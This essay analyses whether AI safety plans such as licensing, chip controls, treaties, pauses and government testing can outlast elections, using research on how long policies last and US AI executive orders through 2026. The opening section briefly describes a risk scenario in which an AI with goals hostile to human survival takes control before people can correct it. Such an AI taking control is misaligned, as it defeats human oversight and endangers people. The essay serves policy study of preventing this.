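# Can AI safety strategies survive a decade of changing governments?

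## What AI safety plans ask of governments, and for how long

AI safety strategies are plans to avoid a catastrophe during the development of very capable AI systems. Some need little more than engineers and money, but many need governments to license developers, keep track of chips, honour a treaty or maintain a halt, and to keep doing so for years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, who helped write it, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development under the plan would take "maybe a decade or so".

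Democracies change governments faster than that. Any ten years in the United States contain two or three presidential elections and five elections to the House of Representatives, and Britain must hold a general election at least every five years. A plan that needs a decade of state action must therefore survive several elections, any of which may bring in a government that campaigned against it. Its chances depend a good deal on what the state has to do, for how long, and under what kind of law.

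### Why the plans run for years

The case for such long state involvement starts from the way developers make AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code written line by line. This process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, and engineers cannot simply write a goal into them. If training produced a system with goals that conflict with human survival, and the system was capable enough to take control, people might get no chance to correct the mistake. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming someone builds AI that is better than humans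 at every task.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that is much more pessimistic than the survey. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, think it may take decades to learn how to shape an advanced AI's goals reliably, which is why the timetables are so long. They also worry about dangers that do not depend on an AI's goals, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons or a war between great powers.

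Convergence Analysis, a research group, uses the military term "theory of victory" for a complete AI safety plan. It combines an endgame, meaning a lasting state of the world in which the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible, with a strategy for getting there. The endgame should have an expected lifetime of hundreds or thousands of years. The strategy should be plausible and give people actions to take rather than rely on luck. The whole plan should also work across a range of possible futures, which might differ in when transformative AI arrives, how fast takeoff is and how hard the technical problem is, according to Convergence Analysis. The party in power should be added to that list, and it is easier to plan for than the others because people know roughly when the next election will be.

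Convergence Analysis also wants the endgame to leave humanity free to change its mind. One of the theories it discusses, an "AI leviathan" with the power to enforce safety everywhere, would survive any election because nobody could reverse it, so a mistake in its design might be permanent. A plan can therefore be too durable, though most of the proposals below are not durable enough.

### What each kind of plan needs from the state

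Licensing, modeled on the rules for nuclear reactors, bars a company from training or releasing an AI model above some limit until a regulator permits it. This requires a legislature to pass a law and the regulator to have staff who can judge applications. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes letting developers build more general models if they can show a regulator that the risk of losing control stays below, say, 0.002% a year, the threshold for nuclear reactors. There is no accepted way to measure that risk for an AI model, so the regulator would have to do research as well as review applications. Licensing has no natural end date. The closest figure is 20 years, from the campaign group ControlAI. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for that long.

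Compute governance limits AI development by controlling chips. Barnett and Scher explain that chips are convenient to control because frontier training takes a great many of them, large numbers are hard to hide, anyone can count them, and the supply chain runs through a few firms. A government has to restrict exports, keep a register of large clusters and inspect them. Agency rules can restrict exports, but a domestic register with inspections probably needs a statute. These controls also weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires and a rival state may learn to make its own. Estimates of how much time compute governance would gain are scarce. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, one commenter made an informed guess that heavy restrictions on supply would gain 15 to 30 years.

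In an international agreement, governments promise one another to stay within limits and let the others check. Each member state also needs a domestic law, since the limits have to bind private companies. The draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (Scher et al., 2026) would cap the size of training runs and put large chip clusters under monitoring. Scher and colleagues would start with the American and Chinese governments, expect nearly all others to follow, and speak of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades". Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China and all the NATO states sign, 33 governments in all, nearly all of them answerable to voters. Finke would set a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

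A pause stops AI development beyond some limit. Barnett and Scher expect a short halt of months to years, to allow time to prepare a moratorium lasting years or decades. Convergence Analysis treats a moratorium as indefinite. A single government could start a pause but not sustain it for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would last only until the next closest country caught up, likely in a couple of years.

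*AI 2040* combines a deal with a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that in this plan the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Americans elect a president twice between the agreement and the restart, in 2032 and 2036. China holds no such elections, so its negotiators would have to judge how far later American administrations would honor the agreement.

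Gan argues that a pause gets harder to hold as it goes on. Chips keep accumulating while development stands still, so each month a country that secretly breaks the deal could reach the frontier faster, and the other side would have less time to react. In Gan's worked example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than at least one side gains from the deal. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come at month 31.8. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts about sixty months. These figures are not forecasts, because they rest on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative calibration. But if a pause does get harder to hold over time, a government that inherits one gets a worse deal than the government that signed it.

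*A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the planners as expecting that even a well-run total pause "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. This is one reason they prefer to keep developing AI slowly while the agreement holds. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they put the chance of their own version collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Friedman objects that the plan assumes a political transformation when it should start small, with limited inspections and domestic laws built to survive a change of leadership. That seems a fair criticism of how the plan pursues its goal, whether or not one agrees with the goal.

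Testing models asks less of governments. A public institute examines new models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. An administration can set up such a body without a new law, and companies can give it access by voluntary agreement. Some proponents want these institutes to do more. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes that they decide when a model has come too close to escaping human control. In either role, the work has no end date, because each new model needs its own tests. An institute that stopped work for two years would miss whole generations of models.

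Some AI safety strategies require little government involvement. Elections barely affect a company's promises about its own models or a laboratory's research into controlling them. This group also includes efforts to protect society against misuse, such as better cyberdefence or screening for dangerous pathogens. Barnett and Scher doubt that these strategies are enough. They have seen no credible account of how a world with so little government involvement stays stable, and they think biological weapons are easier to build than to defend against. Convergence Analysis is more sympathetic to building up defences, but the version it describes includes public investment in defensive technology and bans on some offensive technology. Each new legislature would have to fund the investment, and the bans would require a statute, so this group of strategies depends on government more than it first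 appears to.

*The Scramble* predicts that the first phase of managing superintelligence will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and left the key decisions to about fifteen people. Even if the first phase is that short, someone would still have to count the chips and pay the inspectors under the next president.

### Who can undo what

An executive order is the easiest instrument to cancel. Any president can revoke a predecessor's orders without a vote, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes one policy that was reversed this way three times. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in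 January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. A president also cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, which is a weakness for plans that need inspectors and laboratories.

Agency rules take longer to remove. To repeal one, an agency must normally publish the proposal, invite comments and give its reasons, and a court can reject the repeal if those reasons are poor. The Supreme Court did so in 1983, after the Reagan administration scrapped a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. But Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers, with the president's signature. The law also exempts export-control rules, the main American tool for governing chips abroad, from the usual notice and comment, so a new administration can withdraw them almost as fast as it can revoke an executive order.

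To remove a statute, opponents need another statute or a court ruling against it. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2010, so in practice repeal requires votes from both. Certain budget bills are exempt, so a bare majority can take away a programme's funding. Passing an AI law usually takes 60 Senate votes too. States can pass their own AI laws, but Congress can override them through preemption.

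Treaties usually come last on this ladder. That is the right place for entering one, because two thirds of the senators present must consent, or 67 if all 100 are there. But the Constitution does not say who may withdraw from a treaty, and presidents have done it alone. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress without deciding who was right.

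A treaty's withdrawal clause is the main thing that slows a president who wants to leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. Finke recommends 4 months, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Either period would fit easily into a single presidential term. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restricts withdrawal, but Finke expects that the main thing holding a great power to an AI agreement would be the damage to its reputation from leaving. Congress can also make withdrawal harder through domestic law. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has yet ruled on that law. A statute that carries out a treaty at home also stays in force after withdrawal until Congress repeals it. A statute is therefore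 stronger protection against a hostile president than a treaty alone, which may last little longer than an executive order.

In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal any act, and no parliament can bind the next. The House of Lords can generally delay a bill by about a year but cannot stop it. Ministers can ratify a treaty after giving Parliament 21 sitting days to object, and they can usually withdraw from one without Parliament's approval unless doing so would change domestic law. A British safety law is therefore easier to pass than an American one, but also easier to repeal after a change of government.

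### Repeal and hollowing out

These procedures all concern repeal, the formal cancellation of a policy. A government that dislikes a policy can also hollow it out, leaving it in force while removing its staff, money, scope or enforcement. Suppose a country passes a law requiring companies to get a licence before training a model above a certain size, and gives the regulator 150 staff. An election then brings in a party that opposes the law but lacks the votes to repeal it. The new ministers let the staff shrink to 12, appoint no director, and tell the agency to approve every application within a day. Ten years later the law is still in force, but it has not delayed any training runs since the election.

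That law was never repealed, but it still counts as a failure for a safety plan, which needs a policy to keep having its intended effect. The 60-vote threshold does little to prevent this kind of failure, since a president can leave a post empty or slow enforcement without a vote.

| Strategy | Main legal instrument | Years needed | Governments that must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Statute, with agency rules under it | No end date; 20 years for the national phase of *A Narrow Path* | One for each country with frontier developers |
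| Compute governance | Agency rules for exports; statute for domestic inspection | 15 to 30, on one commenter's guess | The United States and the main chip-making countries |
| International agreement | Treaty, with a statute in each member state | 11 in *AI 2040*; potentially decades for Scher and colleagues | Two to begin; 33 in Finke's scenario; eventually nearly all |
| Pause | Treaty and statutes, perhaps after emergency executive action | Months to years at first, then years or decades | One for about six months; two for perhaps a couple of years; then nearly all |
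| Government testing | Executive order or agency decision; statute if Congress agrees | Open-ended | One |
| Company commitments, technical research, hardening society | Mostly none; yearly budgets for public defences | Open-ended | None for the private work; one or more for public defences |

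## How often new governments undo old policies

Researchers have found that how often American governments cancel inherited policies depends heavily on the kind of policy. Most state measures that narrowly won a referendum were still in effect a century later, while more than half of the federal agencies founded after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. None of these datasets covers AI or treaties, but they provide a starting rate that readers can adjust for the ways AI is unusual.

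### Measures that barely passed

Zach Freitas-Groff compiled the longest record while an economist at Stanford. His abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes more than 800 state policies that went to close referendums from 1900 onwards. He wanted to know whether the vote itself still mattered decades later. Comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would not show this, because popular measures pass more often and would probably have become law eventually anyway.

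He therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. He kept only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. A measure with 50.4% of the vote and one with 49.6% had almost the same support, and something as trivial as the weather could have changed either result. If the two groups look different many years later, the result of the vote is the most likely cause.

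After 100 years, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The second figure is that high because supporters of failed measures often tried again and won within a few years or decades. Few of the remaining measures passed after that. The gap of about 40 points matters most to campaigners deciding whether a vote is worth fighting, while the 80% figure is more useful for a safety plan that is already law.

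Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people lose interest in them. A measure reaches the ballot when attention to it is unusually high, but attention then returns to normal and nobody with the power to change the law gets round to it. He found no sign that voters changed their minds about a policy after living with it, or that policies built up their own support. A measure's topic, political leaning and importance made no difference to whether it lasted, whether he judged importance himself or used official projections of the measure's cost. Attention did have an effect, which he describes as modest. Measures that had drawn more news coverage well before the vote, or that directly affected more people, were less likely to last.

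Laws passed by referendum can be harder to repeal than ordinary legislation. In California, for instance, the legislature can repeal a statute that voters approved only if the voters agree or the original measure allowed it. But Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional and state legislation. The main difference in Congress was that a bill that failed often passed later in a weaker form. He counts a policy as in place if some version of it is, so the 80% counted as in place could include laws that a legislature had weakened.

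### Executive orders

Even executive orders mostly stay in force. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examined all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It used survival analysis to estimate the risk that an order still in force would end in a given year, and how that risk varied with the order's features and the politics at the time. Presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with.

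*Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, corrected errors in Thrower's data and extended it to January 2021. By then, presidents had revoked roughly 1,600 of some 6,500 executive orders, or about a quarter. Many of the revocations were housekeeping. One order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 cancelled more than 360 others, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. It accounted for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data.

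The corrected data also gave unstable results. Lowande and Poznansky could make the estimated effect of most political conditions positive, negative or insignificant by changing which control variables they included. The estimated effect of disagreement between presidents was the most stable. The raw counts are therefore more reliable than any precise estimate of what drives revocation.

One idea is that some orders take full effect at once. They sell land, move equipment or assign staff, and revoking them later may not reverse the physical change. Other orders set a rule that officials have to keep enforcing. Presidents revoked 21% of the first kind and 30% of the second. In 2015, for example, an order from Barack Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that the federal government had given to local police. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then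 the police had returned the equipment and the Defense Department had scrapped most of it. In Michigan, the old armoured vehicles became targets at a National Guard facility. The revocation made no practical difference to what the police received.

A change of party raises the risk of revocation, but less than one might expect. The average order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and a successor from the other party added about 4.5 percentage points. That increase came mainly from orders that need continued enforcement. The estimate for orders with immediate physical effects was too imprecise to show whether a change of party mattered, so the difference between the two kinds is at most suggestive.

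Most AI safety measures are vulnerable to reversal. A duty to report large training runs or a limit on chip exports works only while officials enforce it. Most modern executive orders also depend on continued enforcement. Until the early 1950s, a majority of orders had immediate consequences for government property or personnel, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has.

Presidents can also amend or supersede orders. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same records, reports that presidents altered half of all the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. It also found that presidents were more likely to change orders on salient subjects, and much less likely to revoke an order while the other party controlled Congress. In their first year in office, George W. Bush revoked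 25 of Bill Clinton's orders and amended eight, Obama revoked nine of Bush's and amended four, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's and amended two. The Congressional Research Service also notes a rise since 2000 in the number of orders that presidents sign in their first hundred days, perhaps because transition teams now draft them in advance.

### Programmes and agencies

Programmes created by Congress are less durable than the 80% figure for referendums would suggest. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a programme in its first ten years had a 1% chance of termination each year and a 4 to 5% chance of either termination or substantial alteration. Over the decade, that means about 90% of new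 programmes avoid termination, but only 60 to 66% avoid both.

Programmes were more likely to be ended when control of Congress passed to the other party, and the risk grew with the ideological distance between the new Congress and the one that had passed the programme. The number of programmes ended rose sharply in 1981, for instance, when Republicans had just taken the Senate and gained 35 seats in the House. Spending on programmes also fell by around 4% when the former majority party lost a tenth of its seats.

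Programmes became much more secure after roughly ten years, which Berry and Howell attribute to the interest groups and officials who had gathered around them by then. This is a problem for AI safety plans that need a new policy to last a decade, because those are the years when Congress is most likely to cut or change it.

Agencies are even less durable. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier count by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it covered only executive departments and left out agencies that were both created and ended between his two reference years, 1923 and 1973.

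Lewis names political turnover as one of the main causes of agency terminations. In 1995, after winning a majority in Congress, Republicans closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. They also abolished the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey. Lewis counts both as terminations. Only the first kind would be disastrous for a safety plan, so his 59% figure probably overstates how often the work itself stops. The figure is still high enough to make it risky to rely on an agency to keep a commitment. Lewis points out that if politicians close agencies this often, designing an agency to withstand its opponents may not achieve much.

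He expects agencies created by statute to be harder to close than those created by executive decision, because closing them takes a vote and because they have had more chance to win supporters on congressional committees. An AI testing institute that an administration sets up without a law has neither protection. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that the risk of closure peaks some time after an agency is created, because politicians close an agency only after they have learned something about it. Data on agencies since 1946 support this. In Britain, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially those that the media covered heavily. Meeting performance targets did not affect an agency's chances of survival.

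### The odds over two or three elections

These studies give the risk after a change of party, so the overall risk also depends on how often the party in power changes. The White House changed party in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, or 58%. If each election independently had a 58% chance of changing the party, the probability of at least one change would be 82% over two elections and 93% over three.

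Suppose each change of party reverses a given policy with probability *r*. The policy's probability of surviving is then 1 − 0.58*r* for one election and (1 − 0.58*r*)² for two. The values of *r* below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* for AI policies.

| Chance that a change of party brings reversal (*r*) | One policy survives two elections | One policy survives three elections | Three independent policies all survive two elections |
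|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 11% | 1% |

Lowande and Poznansky's figures imply a value of roughly 0.1 for an average executive order. For a prominent AI order, 0.9 seems a more sensible guess, since Trump revoked Joe Biden's on his first day back in office. The value might be near 0.1 for a statute that both parties voted for.

The formula makes two simplifications, which bias its result in opposite directions. First, it treats elections as independent, which they are not. Since 1952, a party that had held the White House for a single term lost it in 3 of 10 elections, but a party that had held it for two terms or more lost it in 8 of 9. As a result, 17 of the 18 pairs of consecutive elections in the period (all but 1984 and 1988) included at least one change of party. That is 94%, well above the 82% that independence implies.

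Second, with only two parties, a second change brings back the party that made the policy, which has little reason to cancel it. If we count only the first change and use the 94% figure, the policy's chance of surviving two elections is 15% for *r* = 0.9 and 91% for *r* = 0.1. The conclusion barely changes: a policy's prospects over a decade depend almost entirely on *r*, because a change of party in that time is close to certain.

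The last column of the table matters because several of the plans depend on more than one policy surviving. A pause, for example, might require a treaty, a domestic licensing law and a working inspectorate. If each has an 89% chance of surviving and their fates are independent, all three survive only 70% of the time. Their fates are probably linked, because a government hostile to AI regulation would try to undo all three and a friendly one would keep them, which would bring the joint figure closer to 89%. On the other hand, losing one policy might lead to the loss of the others. If the treaty lapsed, legislators might see no point in continuing to bind their own companies.

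### Whether the rates carry over to AI

The policies Freitas-Groff studied lasted because people stopped thinking about them. That seems unlikely to happen with AI, because each new generation of models puts the subject back in the news. His finding about attention, what happened to high-profile executive orders, and the history of the British agencies all suggest that AI policies will be less likely than average to survive.

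How much worse is less clear, because some laws have survived intense hostility. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three domestic measures since 1900 that provoked a major drive for repeal. One was Section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which bar unions from making workers pay dues as a condition of employment. Nine Democratic Party platforms between 1948 and 1980 called for repealing all or part of the act, but the clause is still law. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law of 2010, survived a seven-year Republican repeal campaign that failed in Congress in 2017.

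The third was Prohibition, which was repealed in 1933, fourteen years after its ratification. It was by far the best protected of the three because it was part of the Constitution. Its opponents had argued from the start that the government could not enforce it, and much of the country ignored it. Mayhew and Yan chose these three cases for their intensity, so the cases cannot show how often policies are repealed. But they suggest that opponents can hate a statute for decades without managing to remove it, and that legal protection is weaker when people will not comply.

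Berry and Howell's account of how programmes become safe gives a further reason for pessimism. Old programmes are defended by the people who receive the money and the officials who distribute it. The benefit of an AI safety rule is avoiding a catastrophe, and nobody receives money for that. The costs fall on a handful of very rich companies that can afford to lobby every new Congress. Some of those companies may come to favour a rule once they have paid to comply with it, particularly if it burdens newer rivals more, but they are a small group to rely on compared with millions of pensioners.

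Freitas-Groff thinks state policies last so long that many are more likely to become obsolete for technological reasons than to be overturned by political opponents. AI policies could become obsolete in a few years, because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation. Legislators can update the limit, but each update gives opponents another chance to weaken the law. Leaving the law unchanged is politically safer, but the law eventually has little effect.

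Counts of surviving policies mostly record whether a policy formally exists, so they can include policies that no longer do anything. Many of the orders that Reagan revoked in 1986 had stayed formally in force for years after they stopped having any effect. The Affordable Care Act would also count as a survivor, although Scheffler (2024) describes several of its most consequential provisions as "ghosts", which Congress or the courts have since repealed or scaled back. Some never took effect, including a tax on expensive employer health plans. Congress scheduled the tax to begin years after the act passed, postponed it more than once, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it.

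Scheffler traces such losses partly to a trade-off between enacting a law and entrenching it. The concessions that got the act through Congress made parts of it easier to remove later. The sponsors of an AI licensing bill would face the same trade-off. A start date three years away might win over the last few senators, but a presidential or congressional election would then take place before the first licence was issued.

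## White House AI orders and the government testing institutes

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which did not need a Senate vote, on October 30, 2023. It was the most extensive step the US government had taken on AI, but Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Trump then issued his own AI orders, and in 2026 he changed course several times without an election prompting him to.

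### What Biden's order required

Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. AGORA's archive entry for the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, classifies it as applying mainly to the government and marks it as defunct.

The order's demands on companies were mainly for information. Any developer training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department. The report had to cover the training run, the developer's protections against theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

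The rules that Trump removed did not require developers to pass a test or ask for permission before releasing a model. A company could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day. Semafor later described the rules as requiring safety reviews of frontier models, which makes them sound stricter than they were.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information about it, to demand these reports. Critics thought this stretched a Korean War statute too far. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, so the duty to report never gained the modest protection of an agency rule.

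### What the revocation ended and what survived

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The new order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and placed no duties on companies.

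The reporting duty ended immediately. The Defense Production Act still exists, so a later president could restore the duty as quickly as Trump removed it, but the government would have no reports from the years in between.

Much of the rest survived, usually because it had never depended on the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. The framework, which Congress had asked for in a 2020 law, is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. Some of the rules for the government's own use of AI also survived. The White House replaced Biden's two memoranda on the subject in April 2025, but agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses.

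Companies' testing practices also survived the revocation. In 2023, leading developers had voluntarily promised Biden that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The revocation did not cancel these promises, and the developers had their own reasons to keep testing, since a dangerous release could lose them customers and bring lawsuits. But the order would have required companies to report their test results, and without it a company can stop testing without telling anyone.

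The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework, and that the renamed testing institute examine frontier models for national security risks. These recommendations were addressed to agencies, and companies have no legal duty to follow them. But the plan gave the institute a place in a Republican policy, which mattered a year later.

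### One president, several policies

According to PYMNTS, Trump spent 2025 and early 2026 keeping the federal government away from the AI industry and trying to stop states from regulating it, which was the aim of his Executive Order 14365. Then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws to be dangerous in the hands of hackers. An Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), traces officials' growing concern to that warning.

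Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts that the White House had prepared an order on frontier models and invited AI executives to the signing. Trump canceled the event on the day it was due to take place, May 21, 2026. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, attributes the cancellation to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

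Twelve days later he signed a very similar text as Order 14409. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes one other difference, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted.

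The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a review process. They had to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA uses that benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask for that decision, lend the government the model, and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. These steps are voluntary, and under section 3(c) the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

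The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, though several news reports said it came before public release. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the scheme.

The agencies finished the framework on time but had not published it by August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. That is a large gap, because nobody can recall an open model after release. Five Democratic senators called for a public framework and asked the administration what appeal process, if any, developers would have. The article also rightly notes that a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice if the government makes participation a condition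 of contracts or funding.

### The Anthropic directive

The Trump administration had already shown that it could control a release without the framework. On June 12, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

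The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concluded that its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used this power for chip sales to China, but it had never used it so broadly on an AI model. The wording of the later withdrawal fits this interpretation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as announcing that "a license is no longer required" to export either model.

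Section 3(c) was no obstacle, because it only prevents officials from using that part of the order to justify licensing. Section 5 of the same order confirms that powers Congress has granted elsewhere remain. So the strongest federal action on a frontier model probably rested on a statute that Congress wrote without such models in mind and passed with votes from both parties five years before Biden's order.

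It is doubtful that the directive made anyone safer. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports Anthropic's reply that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and find flaws, which other public models could also do. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and agreed. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

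Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers suspected that the June letter was part of the same political dispute. This is hard to rule out when the government publishes neither its order nor its reasons. The next president will also inherit this discretionary power.

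Next, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model on June 26 to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. No published order compelled the company, and it said publicly that this sort of process should not become the long-term default. Also on June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal officials its frontier models for testing before release. The intervention lasted eighteen days and ended with the kind of early access that the June order had asked companies to volunteer.

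The episode pleased few people. Sacks warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access would undermine the administration's own strategy for winning the AI race. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that appointees were deciding company by company with no law behind the process. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) even found people in the industry who missed Biden's approach. Their preference makes some sense, since Biden's order asked for reports when known triggers were met and never took a product off the market.

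### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition and does not affect how companies build models. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

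The accord that Trump signed that day with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia has more substance. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They also agreed to have an internal team and an independent outside auditor check those controls, and to make a board committee responsible for fixing what the auditors find. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense.

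All of them except xAI had signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. This is some evidence that the industry's promises survive a change of party more easily than rules do. They survive because they require nothing of a new president, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty.

| Document | Duties on federal agencies | Legal duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Many, including standards for testing | Report large training runs, security measures, test results and big clusters |
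| Order 14179 (January 2025) | Review and undo work under Order 14110; write an action plan | None |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Recommendations only | None |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Create a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework | None |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) | None | Obtain a licence before any foreign national uses two named models |
| "Super intelligence" order (September 2026) | Use the new term; propose a definition | None |
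| Industry accord (September 2026) | None | None |

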